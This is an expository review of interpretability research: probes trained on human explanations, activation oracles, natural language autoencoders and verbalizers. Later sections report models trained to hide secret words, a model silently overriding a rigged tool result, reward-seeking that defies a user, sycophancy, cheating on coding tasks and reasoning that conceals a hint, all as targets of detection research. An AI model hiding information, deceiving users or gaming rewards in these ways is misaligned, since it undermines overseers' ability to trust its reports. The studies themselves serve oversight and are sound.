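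Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". In the longer version of the paper, they add that people's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. e-SNLI is an extreme case because its workers already had the answer when they wrote their explanations.

R1-Zero shows that a model can become very good at mathematics without this kind of imitation. It doesn't show that human examples would have held it back, which Guo and colleagues themselves call a hypothesis. To test it, one would have to give the same base model human-written solutions before the same reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from R1, the more readable model that they trained next, in several stages:

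| Model or stage | AIME | Graduate-level science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| R1 after training on readable examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| R1 after more reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

Training on a few thousand readable examples lowered R1's AIME score by almost 19 points. This is weak evidence for the cap, because Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples, and later training more than made up for it. The examples were also based on a model's reasoning rather than a human's. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced more in that style, and people checked the results.

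R1-Zero had also learned from human reasoning before reinforcement learning. Its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code from the web, and the DeepSeek team say this enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

The method needs answers that a program can check. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they were hard to grade. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, since longer training could teach the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

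Rewarding answers alone also made the reasoning hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. R1 reasons in the first person because the team wrote the readable examples that way, since users find it more engaging. The team warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it doesn't show the model thinks like a person. The style makes the reasoning more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful.

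A program can easily check NLI labels, so one could train a model on SNLI in this way without any human explanations. But a model that ignored the premise could still earn the reward on about two-thirds of the items, whatever reasoning it wrote.

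## Experiments on tasks that have no explanations

Rewarding correct answers works on any task whose answers a program can check, but a text-generating probe needs explanations that people have already written. MacAvoy and Cheng worried about models trained on tasks "where no such explanations exist". Most of the experiments that seem to address this worry test something easier.

| Situation | Example | Explanations to learn from |
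|---|---|---|
| New dataset, same task | Moving from SNLI to MultiNLI | e-SNLI's, written for other sentence pairs |
| New task with its own explanations | Algebra problems with worked solutions | The new task's own |
| New task without explanations | The pronoun problems in WinoGrande | None |

Whether a task counts as having no explanations depends on how broadly one defines the task. WinoGrande was released without explanations, but Wiegreffe and Marasović list a set of crowd-written explanations for 273 other pronoun problems. Their list also covers phishing emails, arcade games and self-driving cars, so more tasks have explanations than one might expect.

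### A new dataset for the same task

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues ran their label-first model, trained on e-SNLI, on two other NLI datasets, SICK and MultiNLI, without further training. They read its explanations for the first 100 test items of each and scored those where the label was right. Of the scored explanations, 30.64% were correct on SICK, not far below the 34.68% on SNLI, but only 1.92% were correct on MultiNLI.

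The MultiNLI figure fits one correct explanation out of 52. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.3%, so the true rate could be five times the reported one. The SICK figure fits about 19 out of 62, with an interval of roughly 20% to 44%. The sample is too small to show whether explanations got worse between SNLI and SICK, but the drop on MultiNLI is too large to be chance.

This collapse did not show in label accuracy, which was 57.16% on MultiNLI and 53.54% on SICK. The model's wrong explanations on SICK were mostly true statements on the right topic, while those on MultiNLI were mostly nonsense or off-topic. SICK draws on image captions, as SNLI does, whereas MultiNLI's sources are much more varied. The model's small vocabulary, limited to words reasonably common in SNLI and its explanations, probably made the problem worse.

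Newer models do much better. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of versions of two language models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to output a label and an explanation. Some learned from e-SNLI and others from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations GPT-3 wrote. The researchers then tested the models on 19 other datasets: nine for NLI, six for fact-checking and four for spotting unsupported claims in machine-written summaries. They put everything into NLI form, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, so the relation to be explained stayed the same even though fact-checking is arguably a different task.

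These datasets have no reference explanations, so crowd workers judged whether each model-written explanation justified the correct label. "Yes" scored 1, "weakly yes" 2/3, "weakly no" 1/3 and "no" 0. The workers rated explanations from 13 of the models on one dataset of each type, again only where the model's label was right. The average score was 0.620 overall, 0.655 on SICK, 0.621 on the fact-checking dataset and 0.567 on the summaries, whose source articles were much longer than SNLI's premises.

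The amount of training data made surprisingly little difference, with one exception:

| Model | Trained on | Small sample | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | e-SNLI | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| T5 | e-FEVER | 0.631 | 0.653 |
| OLMo | e-SNLI | 0.643 | 0.408 |
| OLMo | e-FEVER | 0.639 | 0.656 |

The small samples had 64 examples per label for T5, or 192 in total, and 128 per label for OLMo. T5's explanations of new datasets were as good after training on the small sample as after training on more than half a million e-SNLI examples. OLMo got much worse when trained on the full dataset and produced sentences such as "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard." Yang and colleagues suggest that so much training on e-SNLI made OLMo lose some of what it had learned earlier.

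Presumably both models could already explain things to some extent, and the examples mostly taught them what kind of explanation to give. The human effort involved went beyond the 192 examples, because the researchers chose them using a filter that other researchers had trained on people's judgements of explanations for SNLI items. Without the filter, T5 scored 0.621, but each model's score is based on only 120 explanations, so the difference from its score with the filter could be due to chance.

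I would not put much weight on the exact ratings either. One SICK item has the premise "The man is performing a large jump" and the hypothesis "A person in a blue jacket is jumping onto a tall cement wall." Three of the models gave the same explanation, word for word, that the context lacked the relevant information. Different groups of raters scored it 0.889, 0.778 and 0.222. SICK labels this pair a contradiction, but raters gave full marks to an explanation that a large jump doesn't imply jumping onto a wall, which is a reason for choosing neutral.

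### A new task with its own explanations

MacAvoy and Cheng tried their probe once on another task. They took hidden states from Flan-T5, a Google language model, as it processed algebra problems from the AQuA-RAT dataset, and trained the same kind of LSTM to write out the solutions from those states. The LSTM reached a BLEU score of 3.0 and a perplexity of about 1,600.

In one problem, a case contains 96 candy bars, and adding 80% of its capacity fills it. The dataset's solution solves 0.8*x* + 96 = *x* to get *x* = 480. The probe's output begins "IM O 1 ) = ( 5 ( k x + = x" and then mostly repeats the word "Answer". The probe had evidently learned which symbols are common in algebra solutions, but its output shows no sign of this particular equation.

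The students nevertheless took the trial as a sign that their method could apply to models trained for other tasks. The output doesn't support much optimism. They also report no comparison with random numbers for this trial, so it isn't clear that the probe used the hidden states at all. The perplexity was lower than on e-SNLI, but algebra solutions repeat a small set of symbols and may be easier to predict.

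The trial's main limitation was that it couldn't test the students' worry about tasks without explanations. AQuA-RAT supplies written solutions for about 101,000 problems, so the probe had as clear a training target as it had on e-SNLI. The students seem to have recognised how much this matters, because they write that the method would be easiest to extend where a corpus of human reasoning already exists.

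The trial also illustrates the difficulty of comparing scores across datasets. An AQuA-RAT solution gives the steps for finding an answer, while an e-SNLI explanation justifies an answer the worker has been given. Even if the probe had worked on both, its scores would have measured agreement with two different kinds of text, so it would be hard to say which model was closer to human reasoning.

### Why the probe has no training target

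In each of WinoGrande's roughly 40,000 problems, the solver must decide which of two people or things a blank refers to. In one, Brett found information by browsing the internet, unlike Randy, and the blank "prefers using books", so the answer is Randy.

When we probe a model that solves these problems, we can record its hidden states H, and we have the correct answers, but we have no explanations E. We would train a text-generating probe by minimising the average of −log *q*(E | H), which we can't compute without E. Nothing in training would favour a sentence about Randy's reading habits over a string of equals signs. We could train a probe to output "Randy", but that would only show that the hidden states contain the answer.

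Researchers therefore need a substitute for E. They could reuse a probe already trained on e-SNLI, write a few explanations themselves, or have a language model write them.

### Reusing the NLI probe

The e-SNLI probe was trained on DeBERTa's hidden states, in which each of the 768 numbers has a particular role. Another model's states may have a different length, and even if they don't, their numbers will have different roles. One could try to learn a conversion between the two models' states by running both models on the same sentences, but none of these transfer studies tested that.

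The nearest evidence comes from self-explaining models, which avoid this problem because they read the text directly. *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations* (Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues, 2021) trained T5 on e-SNLI's explanations and on WinoGrande's answers, then had it explain its WinoGrande answers. Crowd workers' ratings covered only the explanations for correctly answered items. Even so, two versions of this training scored 8.3 and 8.7 on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100.

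The same approach scored 23.9 and 28.9 on ComVE, where the task is to pick the more nonsensical of two statements. Perhaps this is because ComVE is closer to NLI. Annotators explained many of e-SNLI's contradictions by saying that something cannot happen, and ComVE often requires the same kind of explanation.

T5 had learned English before it saw any of these explanations. A small probe without that advantage would probably do worse.

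Another option is to rewrite the new task as NLI. WNLI, one of the datasets Yang and colleagues used, does this for pronoun problems. The premise contains the pronoun, and the hypothesis replaces it with one of its possible referents. The T5 model trained on all of e-SNLI labelled 45.1% of WNLI's items correctly, worse than the 56.3% it would get by always choosing the more common label. WNLI has only 71 items, so this result is rough, but it suggests that rewriting a task as NLI doesn't guarantee that what a model learned from e-SNLI will transfer.

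### A few hand-written examples

WinoGrande had no explanations, so Yordanov and colleagues wrote 250: 100 for training, 50 for development and 100 for testing. They used only 50 in training. ComVE already had human explanations, but they used only 50 of those to imitate a task with very few. The table gives the range of scores across the ways they combined the data.

| T5 learned from | WinoGrande | ComVE |
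|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI and the new task's answers | 8.3–8.7 | 23.9–28.9 |
| The new task's answers and 50 of its explanations | 34.7–35.9 | 27.7–31.4 |
| All of these | 28.3–44.1 | 38.6–48.5 |

On WinoGrande, 50 explanations written for the task helped far more than e-SNLI's half a million. Adding e-SNLI to the 50 sometimes improved results and sometimes made them worse. The best methods trained on the 50 explanations in a separate final stage, while the two methods that scored below 30 mixed them with tens of thousands of WinoGrande answers.

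On WinoGrande, the model that wrote the best explanations chose the right answer only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky, so raters were often judging a justification for a guess. Many of the acceptable explanations were also trivial, and some just repeated the problem with the blank filled in.

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, did a similar experiment with four tasks: e-SNLI, ComVE, everyday-knowledge questions and offensive social media posts. All four have human explanations, but the researchers used just 48 examples at a time. On average, raters scored explanations from a model with about 3 billion parameters at 43.4 out of 100, GPT-3's at 50.6 and human ones at 76.3. GPT-3 saw between 28 and 45 of the examples in its prompt and had no further training.

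The gap is probably a little larger than these averages show. The expected explanation for every inoffensive post was the same sentence, that the post doesn't imply anything offensive, and GPT-3 scored 92.7 on these posts. If we count only the offensive posts for that task, GPT-3's average over the four tasks falls to 45.6 and the human average to 72.6. The models are also old, and current ones would surely score higher.

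A handful of examples can therefore replace a large set of explanations when the model already writes well. This approach is much less promising for the kind of probe that MacAvoy and Cheng built, because their LSTM failed to learn to write English from half a million explanations and is very unlikely to learn from 50. Researchers could use a pretrained probe instead, but it might produce reasons that don't come from the model being probed.

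Using so few examples also narrows the definition of a good explanation. Thousands of people wrote explanations for e-SNLI, whereas the research team wrote those for WinoGrande, so a probe trained on the WinoGrande explanations would learn that team's idea of a reason.

### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can write as many explanations as a probe needs. In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) automatically built pairs of explanations and answers and trained small models on them. They decided which explanations were plausible by turning the question into an NLI problem. Their method gave the best results at the time on Marasović and colleagues' benchmark, for both answers and explanations. It may be a good way to get small models to explain their answers, but it judges explanations on every task by how well they fit the form of NLI.

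Model-written explanations are a problem for a probe because its target no longer comes from people. Good probe performance would show that one model's hidden states can predict what another model writes. To call this "alignment with human reasoning", we would need to know that model-written reasoning is a good stand-in for human reasoning.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, give some reason to doubt that it is. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems in mathematics, then had language models write 224 answers to the same problems in the role of a student. Experts graded both sets. The researchers took the parts of each answer that had lost marks, split them into steps, and measured how predictable each step was to another language model. Their main score for a step is

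max *p*(*t* | everything before the step),

where *t* ranges over the tokens in the step. It is high if the measuring model expected at least one of those tokens to come next. They repeated the measurement with three models and also calculated perplexity.

| Measuring model | Score, students | Score, models | Ratio | Perplexity, students | Perplexity, models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
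| Qwen3-8B | 0.110 | 0.327 | 3.0 | 90.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.105 | 0.370 | 3.5 | 25.4 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.141 | 0.353 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

By the main score, the model-written steps were about three times as predictable as the students'. They were more predictable in all six comparisons, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The result covers only faulty steps, and the gap may be smaller for correct ones.

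The reason for the gap is less certain. To test whether style explained it, Mao and colleagues had a language model rewrite the students' steps in textbook form without changing the content. The rewritten steps were less predictable, with the Llama model's perplexity rising from 25 to 401, and they concluded that style doesn't account for the gap. But if a change of form alone can raise perplexity that much, differences in form could easily have produced the original gap too. The students' handwriting had also gone through text recognition and a clean-up by a language model, which the model-written answers didn't need.

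When a probe is scored by its loss or perplexity, one trained on model-written explanations could score better than one trained on human explanations just because its target text is easier to predict. Someone comparing the two might conclude that the first probe's model reasons more like a person, even though only the second probe was trained on explanations people wrote.

Using a language model to grade the explanations could add to the problem. When Gemini 3 Pro graded the exam answers, its marks matched the experts' exactly for 67.6% of the model-written answers but only 37.7% of the students'. A second human grader matched the experts on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers. In one geometry problem, a student found the correct area but skipped several required steps. The expert gave 9 of the 14 marks, while Gemini gave all 14 because it credited the student with the missing algebra.

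### When people can't supply good explanations

The tasks discussed so far lack explanations because of the cost of collecting them. Somebody could pay people to explain WinoGrande, for example, but for other tasks, paying people wouldn't be enough.

Some judgements are easy to make but hard to explain. English speakers know that "a big red car" is right and "a red big car" is wrong, but most could say only that the second sounds odd. Tan argues that explaining can require a different and often deeper understanding than choosing the right answer, and doubts that people can give valid explanations for some tasks at all. If researchers insisted on a reason for the word order, people would give one, but it might have nothing to do with how they made the judgement.

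The e-SNLI dataset has a milder version of this problem. When Marasović and colleagues had people rate the human explanations, the scores were 87.9 for neutral pairs, 82.5 for contradictions, and only 63.5 for entailments, where there is often little to add.

Another difficulty is that people may be unable to explain the answers of a model that is better than they are at a task. For example, we could show grandmasters the moves of a chess program that beats every human player, tell them that each move is the best one, and ask why. They would often give sensible explanations, but a move might depend on a line of play that none of them had considered. Like e-SNLI's workers, they would be justifying an answer they had been given, but unlike those workers, they might be unable to check it.

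A probe trained on chess commentators' explanations would learn to write chess commentary. If it failed, the reason might be that the chess program's moves rested on better grounds than the commentators gave. A mismatch with human explanations is therefore not a sign that something is wrong in chess, whereas on e-SNLI one can at least argue that a model should connect a stick with hands.

Researchers can still study such tasks without anyone having to explain a move. They can compare people's mistakes or effort with those of models, or train a system to describe hidden states well enough for another network to reconstruct them from the description.

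### Does fluency solve the problem?

One objection is that new tasks no longer need their own explanation corpora, because current chatbots can explain a pronoun problem, a chess move or a newly invented task without any examples. Even GPT-3 wrote better-rated explanations from a few dozen examples than a smaller model did after training on 48.

I think this is right about producing explanations. It removes the most embarrassing weakness of the e-SNLI probe, that it couldn't write a sentence. But MacAvoy and Cheng wanted to know whether a model's reasoning agrees with people's. That requires something from people to compare it with, and a fluent explanation of a new task provides only the model's side.

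The best response is that people can judge an explanation without having written one. Yang and colleagues used such judgements in place of references, which restores a human standard of a sort. But the raters judge only plausibility, which doesn't show whether they would have reasoned that way or whether the model did. Their judgement is also least reliable on the tasks they know least about, and a fluent writer can exploit that.

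Automatic scoring doesn't avoid this problem. The best automatic measure that Yang and colleagues tested correlated at only 0.484 with the human ratings, and it was trained on judgements about SNLI explanations.

For tasks that people can explain, a fairly cheap compromise would be to have a language model write the training explanations and have people write several explanations for each of a few hundred test items, without seeing the model's answers or reasons. Researchers could then check how often the probe's reason matches one that at least one person gave. The 100 test explanations for WinoGrande are a start, but with only one per item, a probe that gave a different good reason would still be marked wrong.

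## Describing hidden states without human explanations

MacAvoy and Cheng used e-SNLI because they needed sentences to train their probe. Newer verbalizers get their training text in other ways, so researchers can apply them to tasks that have no human-written explanations. This removes most of the work of collecting explanations, but researchers still have to decide what a good description looks like, and they now do so when they write questions and prompts.

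### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights, which researchers train to answer questions about the original model's activations. The question is ordinary text with placeholder tokens in front, one for each activation. At an early layer, the oracle's own hidden state *h* at each placeholder becomes

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

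where *v* is an activation from the original model and ‖ ‖ means a vector's length. In other words, the oracle rescales *v* to the length of *h* and adds it. A researcher can then ask "Is this a positive sentiment?" about activations from a film review without including the review itself.

The training set in *Activation Oracles* has about a million examples, and the researchers knew each answer from the text that had produced the activations. For some examples, they gave an assistant hidden instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and asked the oracle about the assistant's behaviour. For others, they turned seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions. The largest group asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can be used to make these examples, so the supply is unlimited.

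None of these examples includes a question about why a model gave an answer. The researchers hoped that training on simple questions would carry over to harder ones, so they tested the oracles on models with information hidden in their weights. One test reused Cywiński and colleagues' game, with 20 models that each hinted at a secret word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%.

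These are good results for an oracle that had never received activations from a retrained model. But the researchers already knew each secret, whereas nobody knows a model's reason for labelling a sentence pair. Simpler methods were sometimes as good, and on one of the three secret-keeping tests, questioning the model cleverly worked better than the oracle.

### Blind spots and confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at reading that model. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (*leaf*, *moon*, *wave*, *flag* or *book*), then trained oracles on activations from these copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word did so 71% of the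 time, and those trained on a copy hiding the same word did so 35% of the time.

The missing word was still present in the oracle's own hidden states, where a simple probe identified it far more often than chance. The oracle again gave the word a higher probability when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the extra weights from layers 18 to 23. When a model was hiding both *leaf* and *moon*, an oracle trained on *leaf* could still report *moon*.

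This probably happened because every activation in the oracle's training carried a trace of *leaf*, whatever the text was about, while the correct answers depended on the text. Ignoring *leaf* would have improved the oracle's score. Training on e-SNLI similarly pushes a probe to ignore anything that crowd workers don't mention. The evidence comes from one base model and five words, and the effect was weaker when the copies had learned to refuse questions about their secret.

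The 94% is much higher than the 21% in the earlier tests, but the two experiments used different models. The copies in this case trained only on the guessing game, while 90% of the earlier models' training data was ordinary chat, which probably made the secret harder to detect.

Oracles also answer when they have little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of estimating how likely an answer is to be right, using four oracles and 6,000 trials per method for each oracle. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not give a useful estimate. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

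Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. With Qwen3-8B, this share was within about six percentage points of the true accuracy on average. Having the oracle score each of the 20 possible secret words instead of writing freely worked better still. Accuracy rose from between 22% and 43%, depending on the oracle, to between 53% and 65%. Most of the wrong free-text answers had been generic words like "secret" or "password" rather than any of the possible words.

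A researcher who wants to know why a model labelled a pair as neutral has no list of 20 possible answers. The oracle could score each of the eight categories from *LiTEx*. This might well be more accurate than free text, but it would bring back a human definition of reasoning, since people drew up those categories to sort human explanations. If the model's reasoning fit none of them, the oracle would still have to pick one.

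### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, have trained verbalizers without any questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, combined two copies of the model under study:

1. They run the model on some text and record the activation *h* at one layer for one token.
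2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the model's layers up to the one they recorded. It receives *z*, but not *h*, and outputs a vector *R*(*z*).
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring *R*(*z*) closer to *h*.

The quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

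*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report results as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. DeepSeek compared R1-Zero's answers within groups in much the same way.

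This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on example descriptions. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.

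This stage alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The reinforcement learning raised that to between 60% and 80%, and the descriptions kept the style of Claude's lists.

The method needs no explanation corpus, but the researchers still had to define a good description. In their prompt, they suggest features for Claude to consider, such as unclosed brackets, genre, and cause and effect. They also tell it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about", which Claude can only guess from the text. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness". They use a few paragraphs of instructions in place of half a million crowd-written sentences, and they request predictions about text instead of reasons for a label.

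### Steering, audits and false details

One of Anthropic's case studies comes close to explaining an answer. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this account.

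Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing a description would change what the model does. They gave Claude a couplet's first line, which ends in "grab it", and asked for the second. The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, replaced related words such as *carrots*, and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation. When the added vector was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and Claude usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although the researchers put the overall success rate at only about half.

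In that test, the edited description contained the word the researchers wanted, so the vector might simply have promoted "mouse". Another test avoids this problem. A system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude became much more likely to give an odd number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

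The descriptions have also helped in practical investigations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched. This led the team to search for and find training examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. In a separate test, they asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Agents with the autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the model's training data.

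But the descriptions often get details wrong. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims were more reliable when they recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

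The researchers could identify these errors because they had the text, but nobody can check a claim about what the model was "thinking" that way. The researchers therefore made test scenarios more realistic and checked whether mentions of being tested became less frequent in the descriptions. The descriptions generally changed in the expected direction. This shows that the descriptions track the model's suspicion of being tested to some degree, but not that any particular description is right.

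### Starting from false descriptions

A good reconstruction cannot guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap. More generally, let π be any reversible way of rewriting descriptions. If the verbalizer writes π(*z*) instead of *z* and the reconstructor undoes the rewriting first, the error is

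‖*h* − *R*(π⁻¹(π(*z*)))‖² = ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

which is the same as before. The words have to get their usual meanings from somewhere else, mainly from the descriptions that Claude wrote at the start.

A replication on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, tested how much those starting descriptions matter. The researchers used Anthropic's code and changed only what Claude wrote. In one version, they told Claude to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the researchers had another Claude model judge the verbalizer's claims about 1,000 new texts.

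| Starting descriptions | Variance explained at the start | Variance explained at the end | Claims true of the text at the start | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false start made almost no difference to the final reconstruction, but it left the verbalizer with about a tenth as many true claims as the normal start did. Training on reconstruction made the descriptions only slightly truer after the false start, and less true after the normal start.

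False descriptions can work because they still carry information. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that word. Starting from only the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which covers the last word, was enough to reach 0.67. The false claims may also have followed patterns that the reconstructor could learn, such as one sort of falsehood for textile workshops and another for recipes.

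Training removed additions that carried no information. In one version, the researchers ended every starting description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer dropped it within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. In another, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, and mentions fell to 9% after 100 training steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions had to be short, so these additions took up space the verbalizer could use to improve the reconstruction.

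The starting text therefore seems to have little lasting influence where it is irrelevant, but a lot where it is wrong in an informative way. This is a problem for claims about the model's thinking, because Claude's normal descriptions are mostly accurate about the text but only guesses about what the model does with it. If Claude consistently guessed wrong, reconstruction might preserve the mistake. If someone started the verbalizer on e-SNLI's explanations instead, its descriptions would probably keep resembling what crowd workers write, and a good reconstruction would not show that the model reasons that way.

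The replication used a small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Even its normal version was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true. A larger model might correct more of a false start. The Opus version was more accurate but explained less variance, at 0.61, so a higher reconstruction score does not mean truer descriptions.

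### Information that is not in the text

Even a true description may tell us nothing we couldn't get from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on most of their accuracy tests. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison for two earlier kinds of verbalizer in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by giving the model inputs and looking at its outputs.

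One of the methods, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into the prompt of a copy of the model that has had no further training. The other, LIT, trains the copy to answer questions about activations. Activation oracles are trained similarly, but on more varied data. Both methods had previously done well on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the input text, but no activations.

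| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

These are averages over six kinds of question. The verbalizers did no better than a model that had only the text, so these questions cannot show whether a verbalizer conveys anything beyond that text. Li and colleagues also trained a network to rebuild the input from Llama's activations and had an ordinary Llama answer from the rebuilt text. This also averaged 64%. LIT may therefore have been recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

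For a stricter test, they taught a model facts about imaginary people, such as their favourite food and country of origin. The verbalizer had not learned these facts, so it could only get them from the model's activations. In one version of the dataset, the facts fitted the names, which made guessing possible. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts. In a third, they invented both the names and the facts. These are the results for country of origin:

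| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Facts shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Everything invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT apparently answered from general associations, which makes its 72% less impressive. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts, its answers matched the original pairing of names and facts better than the pairing the model had learned. The zeros are less conclusive, because the verbalizer would have had to spell out the name of a country it had never seen. The shuffled test is fairer, since all its answers were familiar words.

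Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the model. A faithful verbalizer should then fail, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%. Guessing could explain some of this, because each question in this version had at most ten possible answers, and a verbalizer that had learned the options would guess correctly at least 10% of the time. The higher scores are harder to explain by guessing and suggest that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge.

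Activation oracles did better on a similar shuffled dataset. In *Activation Oracles*, accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt contained only the person's name, so at least some of this information came from the activations. Still, the retrained models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

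The same doubt applies to Anthropic's audit of the misaligned model, although Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders. The misaligned model had learned from fake documents about an Oxford study of flaws in AI training, and some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the study. The verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so it had learned about the study too. Those descriptions could have come from the activations, the verbalizer's own weights, or both. The difference may not matter to an auditor, since either source reveals the problem, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how the model reached a particular answer.

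The imaginary Models A and B would make a good test for NLI. A verbalizer would convey privileged information if it mentioned the "sleeping" shortcut for Model A but not for Model B.

### Labels from the model's own behaviour

Researchers can also get training labels by running the model again under changed conditions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a verbalizer trained partly on such labels. The researchers added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the model's behaviour, including how a change to the prompt would affect it. They obtained many of the correct answers by sampling the model's responses, which required no human explanations.

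They then tested how well the observer detected problems such as flattery and cheating on coding tasks. They measured the chance that it would score a randomly chosen bad case higher than a good one, where 0.5 is guessing. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts.

Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the model's weights. That may be right, but the two larger models also did worse than the outside model, which had no such training. The training may have suited them badly, so the gap probably overstates the benefit.

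Probes can also be trained on behavioural labels. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one of the options. If a model switched to the suggested answer, they labelled its reasoning "motivated". If it would have given that answer anyway, they labelled it "aligned". They kept only cases in which the written reasoning didn't mention the hint, then trained probes to tell the two groups apart.

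A probe given the model's activations from before it wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all the reasoning. A probe given activations from the end of the reasoning did better. In one model, the hinted option was easy to recover from the activations at the beginning and end of the reasoning but barely recoverable in the middle.

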